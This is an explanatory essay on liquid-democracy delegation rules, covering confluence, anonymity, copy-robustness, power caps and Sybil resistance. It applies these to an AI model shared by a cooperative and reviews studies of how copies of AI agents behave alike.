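The cooperative could test its assistant this way. In the three-person case, the assistant can base its choice only on the names, the votes and the order of the list. Members could change one of these at a time, run each version repeatedly and see which changes affect the choice. If the assistant keeps picking whoever comes first in the list while giving expertise as its reason, they will know that the reason is false. They could also let the model turn everyone's messages into arrows and have a short program choose the path by a published rule. Ada and Emil could then check the program's reason, although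 they would still need to check that the arrows match what people wrote.

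## Copied votes and equal treatment of principals

Suppose that in the cooperative's original dispute Ada ranks Bo first and Emil second, and the program uses breadth-first delegation. Ada's shortest path leads directly to Emil, so the release loses by three votes to two. Bo, whose own vote goes to Dora, is unhappy with this. He asks Dora how she is voting, then logs in and votes yes himself. Ada's paths to Bo and Emil are now equally long, and she ranks Bo higher, so her vote moves to Bo and the release wins by three to two.

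Bo's own vote counted as a yes before and still does. He picked up Ada's vote just by casting his own by hand.

Jan Behrens and Björn Swierczek, two of LiquidFeedback's developers, worry about this trick in The Liquid Democracy Journal (2015). They require that copying a delegate's vote by hand never change the final count. Otherwise, they argue, people with better contacts or more technical skill have an advantage. Bo, for example, can use the trick only if he can find out how Dora is voting and copy her vote in time.

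LiquidFeedback avoids this problem because each person names a single delegate, and Ada's vote reaches Bo whether he votes or delegates. Its developers had at first left out ranked lists of delegates because the lists seemed too complicated. Behrens and Swierczek then proved that, given four properties they consider self-evident, no ranked-list system that respects people's choice of delegates in simple cases can both treat direct and delegating voters equally and avoid "negative voting weight", where a winning proposal loses because one more person delegates to a supporter. In the last of the proof's 26 cases, a proposal leads by nine votes to three until someone who had abstained delegates to a supporter. This closes a symmetrical loop that favours neither side, and a single separate no vote then defeats the proposal. If they had to choose, Behrens and Swierczek would keep equal treatment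 and accept negative voting weight.

### Anonymity and copy-robustness

Later authors turned these concerns into definitions. Let $A_{v,s}$ be the share of participant $v$'s vote that a rule gives to casting voter $s$. If the rule keeps votes whole, every share is 0 or 1. With $N$ as the set of people who delegate, the weight of $s$ is their own vote plus the shares they receive:

$$\pi_s(A) = 1 + \sum_{v \in N} A_{v,s}.$$

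*Anonymity* means that renaming the participants does not change how votes are assigned. (It has nothing to do with secret ballots.) If $\sigma$ is any renaming and $A'$ is the rule's result for the renamed graph, then

$$A'_{\sigma(v),\sigma(s)} = A_{v,s} \quad \text{for all } v \text{ and } s.$$

*Copy-robustness* means that a participant who votes directly instead of delegating does not change the joint weight of themselves and their representatives. Let $R_v$ be the casting voters who receive some of $v$'s vote, and let $B$ be the rule's result once $v$ votes directly. The weight that $v$ then has must equal the weight that these representatives lose:

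$$\pi_v(B) = \sum_{s \in R_v} \big(\pi_s(A) - \pi_s(B)\big).$$

In the example, $v$ is Bo and his only representative is Dora. Dora has a weight of 2 while Bo delegates. When Bo votes, he has a weight of 2 and hers falls only to 1, so their joint weight rises from 2 to 3 and breadth-first delegation fails the test.

This general form comes from *Anonymous and Copy-Robust Delegations for Liquid Democracy* (Utke and Schmidt-Kraepelin, 2024). Brill and colleagues had applied the condition only to people who delegate directly to a casting voter. Depth-first delegation meets the narrower condition but not the general one. Suppose Ada and Bo are each other's first choice, Ada's backup is Dora, and Bo's is Emil. Depth-first delegation sends Ada's vote through Bo to Emil, and Bo's vote through Ada to Dora, who then has a weight of 2. If Bo votes directly instead, he also receives Ada's vote, so he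 and Dora together have a weight of 3.

Depth-first also isn't confluent, since votes that reach the same person may leave along different paths. Breadth-first is confluent, but it isn't copy-robust even in the narrower sense, as the opening example shows. Brill and colleagues call a rule a *sequence rule* if it compares paths only by the ranks along them, as depth-first, breadth-first and MinSum do. They prove that no sequence rule is both confluent and copy-robust, even in the narrower sense.

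BordaBranching avoids this problem because it chooses everyone's arrows together to make the sum of their ranks as small as possible. Suppose it sends Bo's votes straight to Emil, and Bo then votes directly. If another arrangement of the remaining arrows had a smaller sum, restoring Bo's arrow to Emil would give a smaller sum for the original graph, which is impossible because the rule had already chosen the smallest. So everyone else keeps the same arrow, and the votes that used to pass through Bo to Emil stop at Bo.

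This argument works only if ties break the same way before and after Bo's switch. Brill and colleagues therefore use a fixed priority list of participants. When two arrangements tie, the rule finds the first person on the list who gets a better-ranked delegate in one of them, and picks that arrangement. Someone has to be at the top of the list, so the rule is not anonymous.

| Rule | Confluent | Anonymous | Copy-robust (narrower form) |
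|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first | yes | yes | no |
| Depth-first | no | yes | yes |
| BordaBranching | yes | no | yes |

### Why no rule for whole votes has all three

Utke and Schmidt-Kraepelin prove that the empty place in this table will stay empty. No rule that keeps votes whole is confluent, anonymous and copy-robust. The proof needs four people and three preference graphs:

- **Graph 1.** Ada and Bo are each other's first choice. Ada's second choice is Dora, and Bo's is Emil. Dora and Emil vote.
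- **Graph 2.** Ada and Dora are each other's second choice. Ada's first choice is Bo, and Dora's is Emil. Bo and Emil vote.
- **Graph 3.** Only Ada delegates. Her first choice is Bo and her second is Dora. Bo, Dora and Emil vote.

Suppose a rule has all three properties.

1. In graph 1, both votes cannot go to Dora. Swapping Ada with Bo and Dora with Emil leaves the graph unchanged, so anonymity requires the result to stay the same too. But the swap turns "both to Dora" into "both to Emil". For the same reason, both votes cannot go to Emil.
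2. The votes cannot cross over either, with Ada's going to Emil and Bo's to Dora. Ada's vote can reach Emil only through Bo, and confluence would then make it follow Bo's vote to Dora. The only possibility left is that Ada's vote goes to Dora and Bo's to Emil.
3. Graph 2 has the same shape, with Ada and Dora in the loop and Bo and Emil outside it. The same argument sends Ada's vote to Bo and Dora's to Emil.
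4. Now let Bo vote directly in graph 1, which turns it into graph 3. Emil carried two votes before, his own and Bo's, so Bo and Emil together must still carry two. Their own votes already make two, so Ada's vote must go to Dora.
5. Let Dora vote directly in graph 2 instead. This also gives graph 3. Emil carried his own vote and Dora's, so Dora and Emil together must still carry two, and Ada's vote must go to Bo.

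Steps 4 and 5 give different answers for the same graph, so no such rule exists. Both steps need only the narrower form of copy-robustness, since Bo and Dora each delegate directly to Emil. A rule that depends only on ranks is anonymous, so the earlier result on sequence rules follows as a special case.

The contradiction depends on the loops in the first two graphs. Without loops, sending every vote to its holder's best workable delegate keeps votes together and treats everyone alike. When Bo votes directly, nobody else's best workable delegate changes, so he gains nothing by copying. The opening example has no loop, so the cooperative could have prevented Bo's trick by not using breadth-first delegation.

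The proof also assumes that the rule passes on every vote it can. A program that refused to delegate votes caught in a loop could avoid the contradiction, but Ada and Bo would then lose their votes even though both had named a usable backup.

### Splitting the votes in a loop

Fractional delegation, which lets a rule split one person's vote among several casting voters, removes the conflict. Utke and Schmidt-Kraepelin study the *random walk rule*, an idea that Brill had credited to Vincent Conitzer. Picture Ada's vote as a token that moves at random along the arrows until it reaches a casting voter. If $c(u,v)$ is the rank that $u$ gives to $v$, the token moves from $u$ to $v$ with probability

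$$P_{u,v} = \frac{\varepsilon^{c(u,v)}}{\sum_{w} \varepsilon^{c(u,w)}},$$

where the sum runs over all the delegates $u$ accepts. For a small $\varepsilon$ the token nearly always takes the first choice and only rarely a lower one. The rule lets $\varepsilon$ shrink towards zero, and gives each casting voter a share of the vote equal to the chance that the token ends there.

In graph 1, the token moves from Ada to Bo with probability $p = \varepsilon/(\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2) = 1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and to Dora with probability $1-p$. From Bo it moves back to Ada with probability $p$ and on to Emil with probability $1-p$. Let $x$ be the chance that Ada's vote ends with Dora. Either it goes there at once, or it goes to Bo, comes back and starts again:

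$$x = (1-p) + p^2 x, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{1-p}{1-p^2} = \frac{1}{1+p}.$$

As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, $p$ approaches 1 and $x$ approaches ½. Ada's vote splits equally between Dora and Emil, and by symmetry so does Bo's. Dora and Emil each have a weight of 2.

The result satisfies anonymity because swapping the names doesn't change it. Confluence is defined differently for split votes. When Ada's vote passes through Bo, it must have the same chances of ending with Dora or Emil as Bo's own vote. Here, each of the two votes has a ½ chance of ending with Dora and a ½ chance of ending with Emil.

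If Bo votes directly, Ada's token goes to him with a probability that approaches 1, so he receives her whole vote. Bo then has a weight of 2, and Dora and Emil have 1 each. Before Bo voted directly, Dora and Emil were his representatives and had a joint weight of 4. The three together still have 4, as copy-robustness requires.

The balance between the sides can still shift. If Bo votes no, as Emil does, a result of 2 to 2 becomes 3 to 1 against the release. Bo's representatives disagreed with each other, so he has taken a side rather than copied them, and Ada's vote has followed his because she ranks him first. If he could cast half a yes and half a no, the result would stay at 2 to 2.

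Utke and Schmidt-Kraepelin also prove that the random walk rule always gives the same shares as averaging over all of BordaBranching's tied arrangements. Graph 1 has two of these, each with a rank sum of 3. In one, Ada gets her first choice and both votes end with Emil; in the other, Bo gets his and both end with Dora. Averaging the two again splits each vote equally between Emil and Dora. The proof uses a theorem that a random walk's chance of ending at a given casting voter is a weighted average over all possible arrangements. An arrangement whose ranks add up to $k$ has a weight proportional to $\varepsilon^k$, so as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, only the arrangements with the smallest sum still matter. Their number can grow very quickly with the size of the group, but the paper gives an algorithm that finds the shares in polynomial time without listing them.

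The cooperative could also draw one of the tied arrangements at random. No vote would then be split between paths, and Ada and Bo would have the same chance of getting their first choice. But in graph 1 the draw would decide the release, because whoever wins it would cast three of the four votes.

### What the theorem means for a shared assistant

Nobody seems to have applied this theorem to AI systems, but it applies to the cooperative's assistant if members rank their delegates, their delegations can form loops, and the assistant must pass each member's whole vote to one casting voter. Even a more capable model could not then be confluent, anonymous and copy-robust at once.

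The premise about whole votes is the easiest to drop. Yang and colleagues' formula for an assistant with several users allows any nonnegative weights, so the assistant can give Dora and Emil the weights that the random walk rule produces, including fractions. It still either releases or waits, depending on which option has the larger total weight.

Splitting is harder when the assistant has to route something indivisible. It can divide a budget of €10,000 in any proportion, but a customer's complaint needs one person to answer it, and nobody can partly obey an instruction to delete a database. A lottery comes close to splitting a stream of complaints. If Dora and Emil had equal odds of receiving each complaint, each would answer about 50 out of 100. But the members might well refuse to use a lottery for a single irreversible decision, such as who may approve the deletion, and they would then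 have to give up one of the theorem's three properties.

Many organisations would willingly give up anonymity. A company that wants its chief executive to outrank its engineers can use seniority as the priority order in BordaBranching, which keeps each vote whole, sends it along a single path and is safe from copying. But seniority has a limited effect. If Ada is the chief executive in graph 1, she gets her preferred delegate, Bo, and her vote goes on to Emil even if she would prefer Dora to win. AI companies' published priority orders don't help the cooperative, because they rank all its members equally.

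An assistant may also break anonymity even if nobody intended it to, for instance by deferring to a familiar name. Members can test for this by swapping two names throughout the instructions and checking that the routing swaps in the same way.

Copy-robustness probably matters more with AI agents than with people. Bo had to talk to Dora and log in before the deadline, but a personal AI agent could watch for Dora's instruction and resend it as Bo's within seconds, on every decision. Under breadth-first delegation, members with such agents would attract votes that members without them could not, which is the inequality Behrens and Swierczek feared. A copy-robust rule would remove the reason to run these agents.

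### One principal with many agents

Copy-robustness compares two situations with the same participants, so it doesn't protect against someone who adds participants. Suppose Emil registers two AI agents as members of the cooperative and both vote no. If Ada's vote goes through Bo to Dora, the release wins by three votes to two without Emil's agents and loses by four to three with them. No delegation rule can detect this from the preference graph, and anonymity requires the rule to treat Emil's agents like everyone else.

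Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025), which concerns markets, distinguishes *principals*, the real actors, from *identities*, which are all that appear in the mechanism's input. Each identity has exactly one owner and is a Sybil if that owner controls another identity. In these terms, the cooperative wants equal treatment of principals, but a delegation rule can guarantee only equal treatment of identities. The two coincide when every principal has one identity. Otherwise, the assistant needs information from outside the graph about who owns which identities.

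The number of agents can be far larger than the number of principals. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could identify only around 17,000 human principals, or almost 90 agents for each. Having several agents isn't fraud, and the researchers may have missed some owners. Still, a vote among Moltbook's agents would be a poor measure of what their owners wanted.

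Online services can check that each account belongs to a different person, for example with biometric scans. *Toward Web 4.0* points out that these checks do not work for AI agents, which have no body to scan and which anyone can duplicate at almost no cost. It concludes that no current standard guarantees that AI voters are distinct entities.

But it may not matter to the cooperative whether two agents are distinct, as long as it knows whose they are. Reid and colleagues propose issuing at most one root credential to each human and binding every agent to its human principal, so that others can see when several agents belong to the same person. An aggregator could then give each principal one vote, however many agents they run. Two members would still get two votes, even if their agents ran on the same model.

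Existing products and proposals of this kind do not all establish the same thing. Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, reports that the company World has launched tools for banks that combine biometric checks for a live person, cryptographic credentials and verification of AI agents. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes tying each agent to a verified legal entity, which would make fake identities more expensive. But one person can own several companies, so a verified owner isn't necessarily a distinct human. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists as a threat an attacker who runs a swarm of agents, each with a valid identity. Checking each credential separately would not reveal that attack.

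The link between an agent and its principal can also be lost when agents create or hire other agents. *AI Identity* (2026) identifies the central accountability gap as the lack of a deployed standard for verifying delegation chains with several steps. If Emil's agent starts a second agent, and that one registers a third, the cooperative may have no reliable way to trace the third back to him.

This problem is more serious in some settings than in others. The cooperative knows its five members and can issue the credentials itself. On the open internet, Reid and colleagues find that the technical standards are mature but that no widely trusted body issues credentials for agents. People who host their own agents have no obvious issuer. Credentials are also hard to withdraw because nobody can reliably notify everyone who might check them, so current systems let them expire quickly instead, which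 works poorly for long-running agents. Even perfect records of ownership would not expose an attacker who takes control of other people's agents, since each of those agents has a genuine principal.

### Judging copies by what they say

Where ownership is unknown, an aggregator might try to recognise copies by their content. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) develops a method for news feeds. If every post has the same chance of appearing, someone who adds $\ell$ variants of a message to a feed of $n$ posts gets a share of $\ell/(n+\ell)$. With 5 posts and 20 variants, that share is 80%, and it approaches 100% as more variants are added. The paper's method instead makes similar posts share their weight. In the simplest version, posts that are similar to exactly the same others form a group, every group gets the same total weight,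 and its members divide it equally. The full method combines the results for many thresholds of similarity. The variants' combined share then has a ceiling that depends only on how much they differ, however many there are.

A measure of similarity based on content alone would be a poor way to count votes, because everyone who votes yes sends the same message and would be treated as a copy. If the measure put all the yes votes in one group and all the no votes in another, each side would get half the weight, and a hundred members could only tie with one. A measure of how accounts behave might work better. Berriaud and colleagues leave the choice of measure open, and Reid and colleagues also suggest looking for suspicious clusters in agents' behaviour and account data.

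*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that the difficulty is general when an aggregator uses reports as evidence. Identical reports can come from one source that several agents repeated or from several sources that agree. These cases call for different degrees of confidence, but the reports alone are not generally enough to tell them apart.

Bara also tested this with more than 20,000 calls to a language-model agent, using invented documents. When one report came from one document, the aggregator's range for the answer contained the true value in 94% of cases. When 32 reports came from the same document and the aggregator treated them as independent, its ranges were far too narrow and contained the true value in only 26% of cases. Raising the number of independent sources to 16 while keeping the number of reports fixed removed the problem. A filter that looked for duplicates by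 similarity hardly helped. Its estimate of the number of groups changed by 1.4 when Bara changed how similar the reports looked, but by only 0.04 when he changed the true number of sources by a factor of four.

In a vote, whose opinion it is matters more than where it came from. If Ada and Bo both rely on the same bug report, the second opinion adds little evidence to the first, but on an equality-based view of voting each person is still entitled to a full vote. If Emil's two agents study different parts of the database, they may provide two independent pieces of evidence, but Emil is still entitled to only one vote. An assistant that both weighs evidence and counts votes therefore needs separate records of where each claim came from and which person each agent represents.

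## Limits on how much power one delegate can hold

In the early 2010s, a few members of Germany's Pirate Party gathered many votes through LiquidFeedback. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) analysed the party's complete records from August 2010 to November 2013, covering 13,836 users and almost half a million votes on 6,517 proposals. Most voters held no delegations, but 38 held more than 100. This inequality grew as delegations between small groups of members gave way to delegations to "super-voters" who did not delegate back.

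To see how much this mattered, Kling and colleagues recounted every vote without the delegations. The result stayed the same in 84.9% of cases. They also found that powerful voters reversed, on average, about one in three of the results they could have reversed, and sided with the majority more often than ordinary members did. The recount has a weakness because it leaves out everyone who delegated, and some of them would have voted themselves if they couldn't delegate. Kling and colleagues also warn that super-voters who hold back now may not always do so.

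The party nevertheless seems to have lost members because of the super-voters. Many users became inactive after a debate about whether the system was still democratic. Gölz, Kahng and colleagues (2018) add in *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* that a super-voter is an attractive target for bribes, and that a few super-voters may find it easier to make private deals than to persuade everyone else in public.

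The number of votes someone holds is only a rough measure of their power. Kling and colleagues give the example of three voters with 5, 4 and 1 votes. If a proposal needs more than half the votes, the person with one vote is as powerful as the person with four, because either can form a majority with the first voter, but the two of them cannot win without that voter. In the cooperative, someone with three of the five votes has as much power as someone with all five.

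### Why a cap conflicts with the right to delegate

A power cap limits how many votes one participant may carry. Brubach and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee both the right to delegate and a cap lower than the number of participants. This holds whether people name one delegate, rank several or give an unranked list.

Their proof needs only two people. If Ada wants to delegate to Dora, the right to delegate gives Dora two votes, and a cap of one forbids it. The same argument works for a group of any size $n$:

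1. Dora votes, and everybody else accepts Dora and nobody else.
2. Each of the other $n-1$ people has a path to a casting voter, so the rule must pass on all their votes.
3. Dora is the only casting voter, so she casts all $n$ votes.
4. This breaks any cap below $n$.

Splitting votes does not help here. Let $A_{v,s}$ again be the share of $v$'s vote that goes to casting voter $s$. The right to delegate requires each person's shares to add up to 1, and with Dora as the only casting voter, each person's single share is 1. Her weight is therefore

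$$\pi_{\text{Dora}} = 1 + \sum_{v \neq \text{Dora}} A_{v,\text{Dora}} = 1 + (n-1) = n.$$

A lottery fails for the same reason, because every draw sends every vote to Dora.

With several casting voters, splitting a vote can reduce the largest weight. If Ada accepts Dora or Emil as her delegate and both of them vote, passing on her whole vote gives one of them a weight of 2, while splitting it in half gives each of them 1.5. But if $m$ people, including the casting voters among them, can reach only $k$ casting voters, then one of those $k$ must carry at least $m/k$ votes under any rule. In a party of 1,000 where ten people vote and everyone else delegates, someone must carry at least 100 votes.

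The earlier theorems about single paths and copied votes required a loop in the preference graph. This one requires only a popular delegate, so it is much more likely to apply to a real group. A designer can give up the right to delegate, or give up the cap and instead keep the largest voting weight as small as people's delegation preferences allow. Researchers have proposed a rule of each kind.

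### A rule with a strict cap

*GreedyCap* comes from work by Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia on how accurate delegated voting can be. As Brubach and colleagues describe it, the rule takes unranked lists and a cap $C$, and works as follows:

1. Find the person whom the most remaining people accept as a delegate.
2. Give that person the votes of up to $C-1$ of those people.
3. Remove all of them from the graph and start again.
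4. When nobody can delegate any more, everyone who still has their own vote must cast it.

In the cooperative's original dispute, Ada accepts Bo or Emil, Bo accepts Dora, and Cem accepts Emil. With a cap of three, Emil receives Ada's and Cem's votes, and Dora then receives Bo's. The release loses three to two, and Emil decides the matter alone despite the cap.

With a cap of two votes, Emil can take only one besides his own. If he gets Ada's, Dora gets Bo's and Cem has to vote. If he gets Cem's, the rule can either give Bo's vote to Dora, so that Ada has to vote, or give Ada's vote to Bo, who then has to cast it along with his own. Dora and Emil disagree, so Cem, Ada or Bo casts the deciding vote, depending on how the rule breaks ties, even though all three had asked not to vote.

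GreedyCap is fast, and it is easy to explain where a vote went, because each vote moves at most one step. But that means Bo cannot pass Ada's vote on to someone he trusts. The rule's design also rests on the assumption that loops do not occur.

### A rule that spreads votes evenly

Gölz and colleagues reject caps because voters can get around them. If LiquidFeedback refuses to pass Ada's vote to Emil, she can ask him how he is voting and enter the same vote by hand. Emil then has as much power as if she had delegated to him, but the system doesn't record it.

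They propose a voluntary approach instead. People who would be happy with any of several delegates name them all, and a central rule picks one for each person so that the heaviest casting voter is as light as possible. The idea comes from connected vessels, in which water settles at the same level. The rule has four steps:

1. Leave out everyone who has no path to a casting voter, since no rule could use their votes.
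2. Give each remaining person one unit of flow, which stands for their own vote.
3. Require each person who delegates to send everything they hold along one arrow. The weight of person $v$ is then $w(v) = 1 + \sum_{u \to v} w(u)$, where the sum runs over the people who send their votes to $v$.
4. Among all the ways of doing this, choose one that makes the largest weight of any casting voter as small as possible.

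Suppose Fay joins the cooperative and votes, Bo delegates to Dora, Cem delegates to Emil, and Ada accepts Bo or Fay as her delegate. If Ada's vote goes through Bo, Dora casts three votes, Emil two and Fay one. If it goes to Fay, all three cast two votes each, so the rule picks Fay.

The fourth step is hard for large groups. Even if nobody names more than two delegates, it is NP-hard to guarantee a result within a factor of $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 k$ of the best one, where $k$ is the number of casting voters. With 1,024 casting voters, that factor is 5. This is the worst case, but in simulations a standard solver found the exact optimum for groups as large as any that had used liquid democracy.

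A simple shortcut came close to the optimum. It goes one at a time through the people who delegate, follows each of their options to a casting voter, and picks the option whose voter currently has less weight. For Ada, it would compare Dora's two votes with Fay's one and choose Fay.

To estimate the benefit, Gölz and colleagues imagined a group that people join one by one. Each newcomer delegates with probability $d$ and names earlier members at random. Suppose first that newcomers name only one delegate, and let $S_t$ be the first member's weight when the group has $t$ people. The next newcomer's vote reaches the first member with probability $d \cdot S_t/t$, so on average

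$$\mathbb{E}[S_{t+1}] = \left(1 + \frac{d}{t}\right)\mathbb{E}[S_t],$$

which grows in proportion to $t^{d}$. If half of the newcomers delegate, the first member can expect about 113 votes in a group of 10,000 and about 1,130 in a group of a million.

If newcomers name two delegates and the shortcut picks between them, the largest weight any voter holds is only $\log_2 \log t$ plus a bounded amount, where $t$ is the number of voters. As that number grows from 10,000 to a million, the first term grows by less than one vote. In simulations where newcomers favoured popular delegates, a second name still reduced the largest weight a great deal, and further names reduced it only a little more. All of these results come from artificial graphs, because the Pirate Party's data privacy officer could not share the real ones.

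Choosing at random between the two names did about as badly as having only one, so tossing a fair coin to avoid an arbitrary decision gives up most of the benefit of asking for a second name. Splitting votes barely lowered the heaviest weight below the optimum for whole votes. Gölz and colleagues therefore prefer whole votes, which leave each person with one representative to hold to account.

The flow-based rule respects the right to delegate and can give everyone a single path, but people cannot say which delegate they prefer. The rule may also have to choose arbitrarily between equally even results, and switching to a delegate who favours "no" can help "yes" to win.

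Letting voters name two possible delegates does not limit anyone's power if everyone wants the same delegate. In one set of simulations, newcomers were so strongly drawn to popular members that 98.8% of those who delegated named the voter with the most votes for both choices. One person then received nearly all the votes. Gölz and colleagues call this wildly unrealistic. That seems fair for a political party, but less clearly so for AI models, because one product can serve any number of people at once.

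### When concentrated votes make decisions less accurate

Suppose the cooperative wants to know whether the new version will corrupt customers' data, a question with a correct answer. Emil has a 90% chance of being right, the other four members each have a 60% chance, and their errors are independent. If all five vote, the majority is right about 79% of the time. If everyone delegates to Emil, the decision is right 90% of the time. But if the cooperative had Emil and 100 members who were each right 60% of the time, direct voting would be right about 98% of the time, compared with 90% if everyone delegated to Emil.

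The larger group does well because of Condorcet's jury theorem. As Strnad (2025) explains in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, the theorem assumes that everyone has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that the judgments are independent. The majority's chance of being right then rises toward certainty as the group grows. When 100 people delegate to Emil, their own judgments no longer count, however good his may be. Strnad finds that partial abstention, in which people cast only part of their voting weight, does well on accuracy compared with transferring votes. It lets less certain members reduce their influence without choosing someone to receive it.

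Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia asked whether any way of delegating can avoid this loss. Halpern, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *In Defense of Fluid Democracy*, explain the result and respond to it. If $V_i$ is 1 when person $i$ would vote correctly and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the number of votes $i$ casts after delegation, the *gain* from delegating is

$$\text{gain} = P\Big(\sum_i w_i V_i > \tfrac{n}{2}\Big) - P\Big(\sum_i V_i > \tfrac{n}{2}\Big).$$

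A way of delegating has *positive gain* if it beats direct voting in some cases. It *does no harm* if, for any margin above zero, it is never worse than direct voting by more than that margin once the group is large enough.

Kahng and colleagues proved that no *local* rule can have both properties. Under a local rule, each person's choice depends only on the people around them in a social network, and people delegate only to someone more competent. Ada may be right that Emil knows more than she does, but she cannot see that thousands of others have also delegated to him, so his occasional mistakes now decide the outcome.

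Kahng and colleagues showed that a central rule can satisfy both properties if it limits how many votes anyone receives, as GreedyCap does. The limit must grow more slowly than $\sqrt{\log n}$, where $n$ is the number of voters. For a million voters, $\sqrt{\log n}$ is only about 3.7. The theorem restricts how the limit grows with $n$, so it does not prescribe a cap of three votes, but it leaves very little room for super-voters.

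Halpern and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion by changing the assumptions. In their model, anyone may delegate to anyone, and people's competence is drawn at random from a continuous distribution. They study three patterns of behaviour. In the first, people delegate with a fixed probability and pick at random among those more competent than themselves. In the second, less competent people are more likely to delegate, but they choose delegates without regard to competence. In the third and most general, everyone is equally likely to delegate, and they are more likely to choose more competent people.

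Both properties hold under all three patterns, without any central rule. The proofs show that, with high probability, the largest share of votes held by any one voter shrinks towards zero as the group grows, and that delegation raises the average competence behind the votes. These two results are enough to prove both properties, even assuming that everyone caught in a loop votes wrongly.

The results disagree because they make different assumptions about how concentrated voters' choices are. In the network model, thousands of people may have the same expert as their only better-informed neighbour. In Halpern and colleagues' three patterns, the chance that a newcomer picks any particular person shrinks as the group grows, so nobody keeps a fixed share of the votes. The Pirate Party's super-voters suggest that real people fall somewhere in between. An AI model that a fifth of all voters use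 would keep that share of the votes no matter how many people joined, so the optimistic result would not apply.

### Delegation among one model's answers

Researchers can use language models to test delegation on thousands of questions with known answers. A common way to improve a model's answer is to ask it the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) replaced that majority vote with delegation in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*.

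A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, answered each question 128 times, and the answers were divided into 16 groups of eight. Each group votes for its most common answer. The more its eight answers agree, the more of its vote it keeps. It passes the rest to groups whose written reasoning resembles its own. Those groups keep or pass on what they receive by the same rule, until every fraction of a vote has gone to an answer.

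On 12,032 multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, delegation was right 42.2% of the time and majority voting 40.7%. Among the 8,099 questions without a very large majority, delegation corrected 366 wrong majority decisions and overturned 185 correct ones. The highest accuracy possible by choosing among the groups' answers was 44.7%, so delegation's gain of 1.5 percentage points is small but a fair part of the 4 points available.

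Sakai and colleagues also derive a condition for when delegation overturns a majority. Suppose $k$ of $n$ groups choose answer A and $m$ choose answer B, with $k \geq m$. Let $\alpha_A$ be the share of its vote that each A group keeps, $r_A = (1-\alpha_A)/\alpha_A$ the ratio of what it passes on to what it keeps, and $\lambda_A$ the part of its passed-on vote that goes to B groups. With the same symbols for B, answer B wins exactly when

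$$n\,(r_A\lambda_A - r_B\lambda_B) > k - m.$$

On one philosophy question, ten groups chose a wrong answer and six chose the right one. The ten kept 29% of their votes on average and sent 53% of the rest to the six. The six kept 33% and sent back 48%. The left side of the formula comes to about 5.4, which is more than the margin of 4, so the six won. The formula treats all groups on one side as identical, but it predicted the winner for 96.5% of the less one-sided questions where one of the two leading answers won.

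It also shows that a majority of 12 to 4 can never lose if its groups keep at least two thirds of their votes. But the condition doesn't depend on which answer is right. Delegation made things worse on an engineering question where the model was more consistent about a wrong answer.

These results are hard to apply to a group of principals. Sakai and colleagues could freely split and redirect the votes of a model's sampled answers because those answers are not owed equal weight. If ten members wanted to wait and six wanted to release, it would be hard to defend an assistant that sided with the six because their messages were more alike.

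### One model behind many delegates

If everyone accepts the same AI system as their only possible delegate, a rule that must follow everyone's choice cannot cap that system's share of the votes.

The company behind an AI delegate could get around a cap on votes per delegate by running a separate copy for each voter, as with the three copies that served Ada, Bo and Cem. This might go undetected, since the formal model in *Toward Web 4.0* gives each agent its own identifier and allows the underlying AI model to be hidden.

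A cap per model would require companies to disclose which model each agent runs on. Even with full disclosure, the theorem applies to models as it does to individual delegates, because some people would have to give up the model they want. How much this matters depends on how similarly copies of a model behave. If their judgments were independent, 10,000 copies would be much like 10,000 people.

Experiments suggest that copies of a model can be very alike. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini commute every day on one of two identical roads. If $n$ of $N$ commuters choose a road, the trip takes $20 + 80n/N$ minutes, so an even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip. Each agent had its own recent travel times and a daily message. When the message named the road that was less crowded the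 day before, trips averaged 64 minutes.

The researchers then added one sentence warning that many drivers were expected to see the same message and switch to that road. About 96% of the agents now stayed on the crowded road, and the average trip rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, a single agent could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching, but hardly any did, even after 100 days.

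Groups of 20 people who received the same warning stayed close to an even split, because some consistently followed it and others consistently went against it. They averaged about 62 minutes. In agent groups of the same size, 98 out of 100 agents almost never followed the warning. In mixed groups of 15 agents and five people, the people learned to take the empty road and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80.

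The effect varies between models. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4 mini's trips fell to between 70 and 75 minutes when it reasoned first. But more reasoning did not always help, since agents running the newer GPT-6 Luna crowded onto one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning. All the prompts asked agents to think about how others might react, which may have encouraged this behaviour.

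Correct information can have a similar effect. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave agents a choice between two servers. Server A had just recovered from a failure and could process six jobs per round, though the status report still listed it as down. Server B could process two. At the last round, nine agents still had a job to finish. If $m$ of them choose A and $b$ choose B, the number of finished jobs is

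$$C(m,b) = \min(m,6) + \min(b,2).$$

If nine agents sent seven requests to server A and two to server B, they would finish eight jobs. When the agents learned that someone else's job had just succeeded on A, nearly all the copies of four models chose A, so they finished about six jobs and left B unused. Copies of a fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, tended to choose B, the smaller server, and finished 4.9 jobs on average. Nine agents that each independently chose A with a probability of 74% would have finished 7.4 jobs on average.

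Each agent acted sensibly on the evidence it had, but the agents had identical prompts and so the same probability of choosing each server. To change this, the researchers added an unexplained number to each prompt. When all nine agents in a group got the same number, GPT-6.1 Sol finished 5.1 jobs and Gemini finished 5.5. When each agent got a different number, both finished 7.25, although the overall share of requests to each server hardly changed. Claude Haiku 5.5 kept sending every request to server A regardless of the number.

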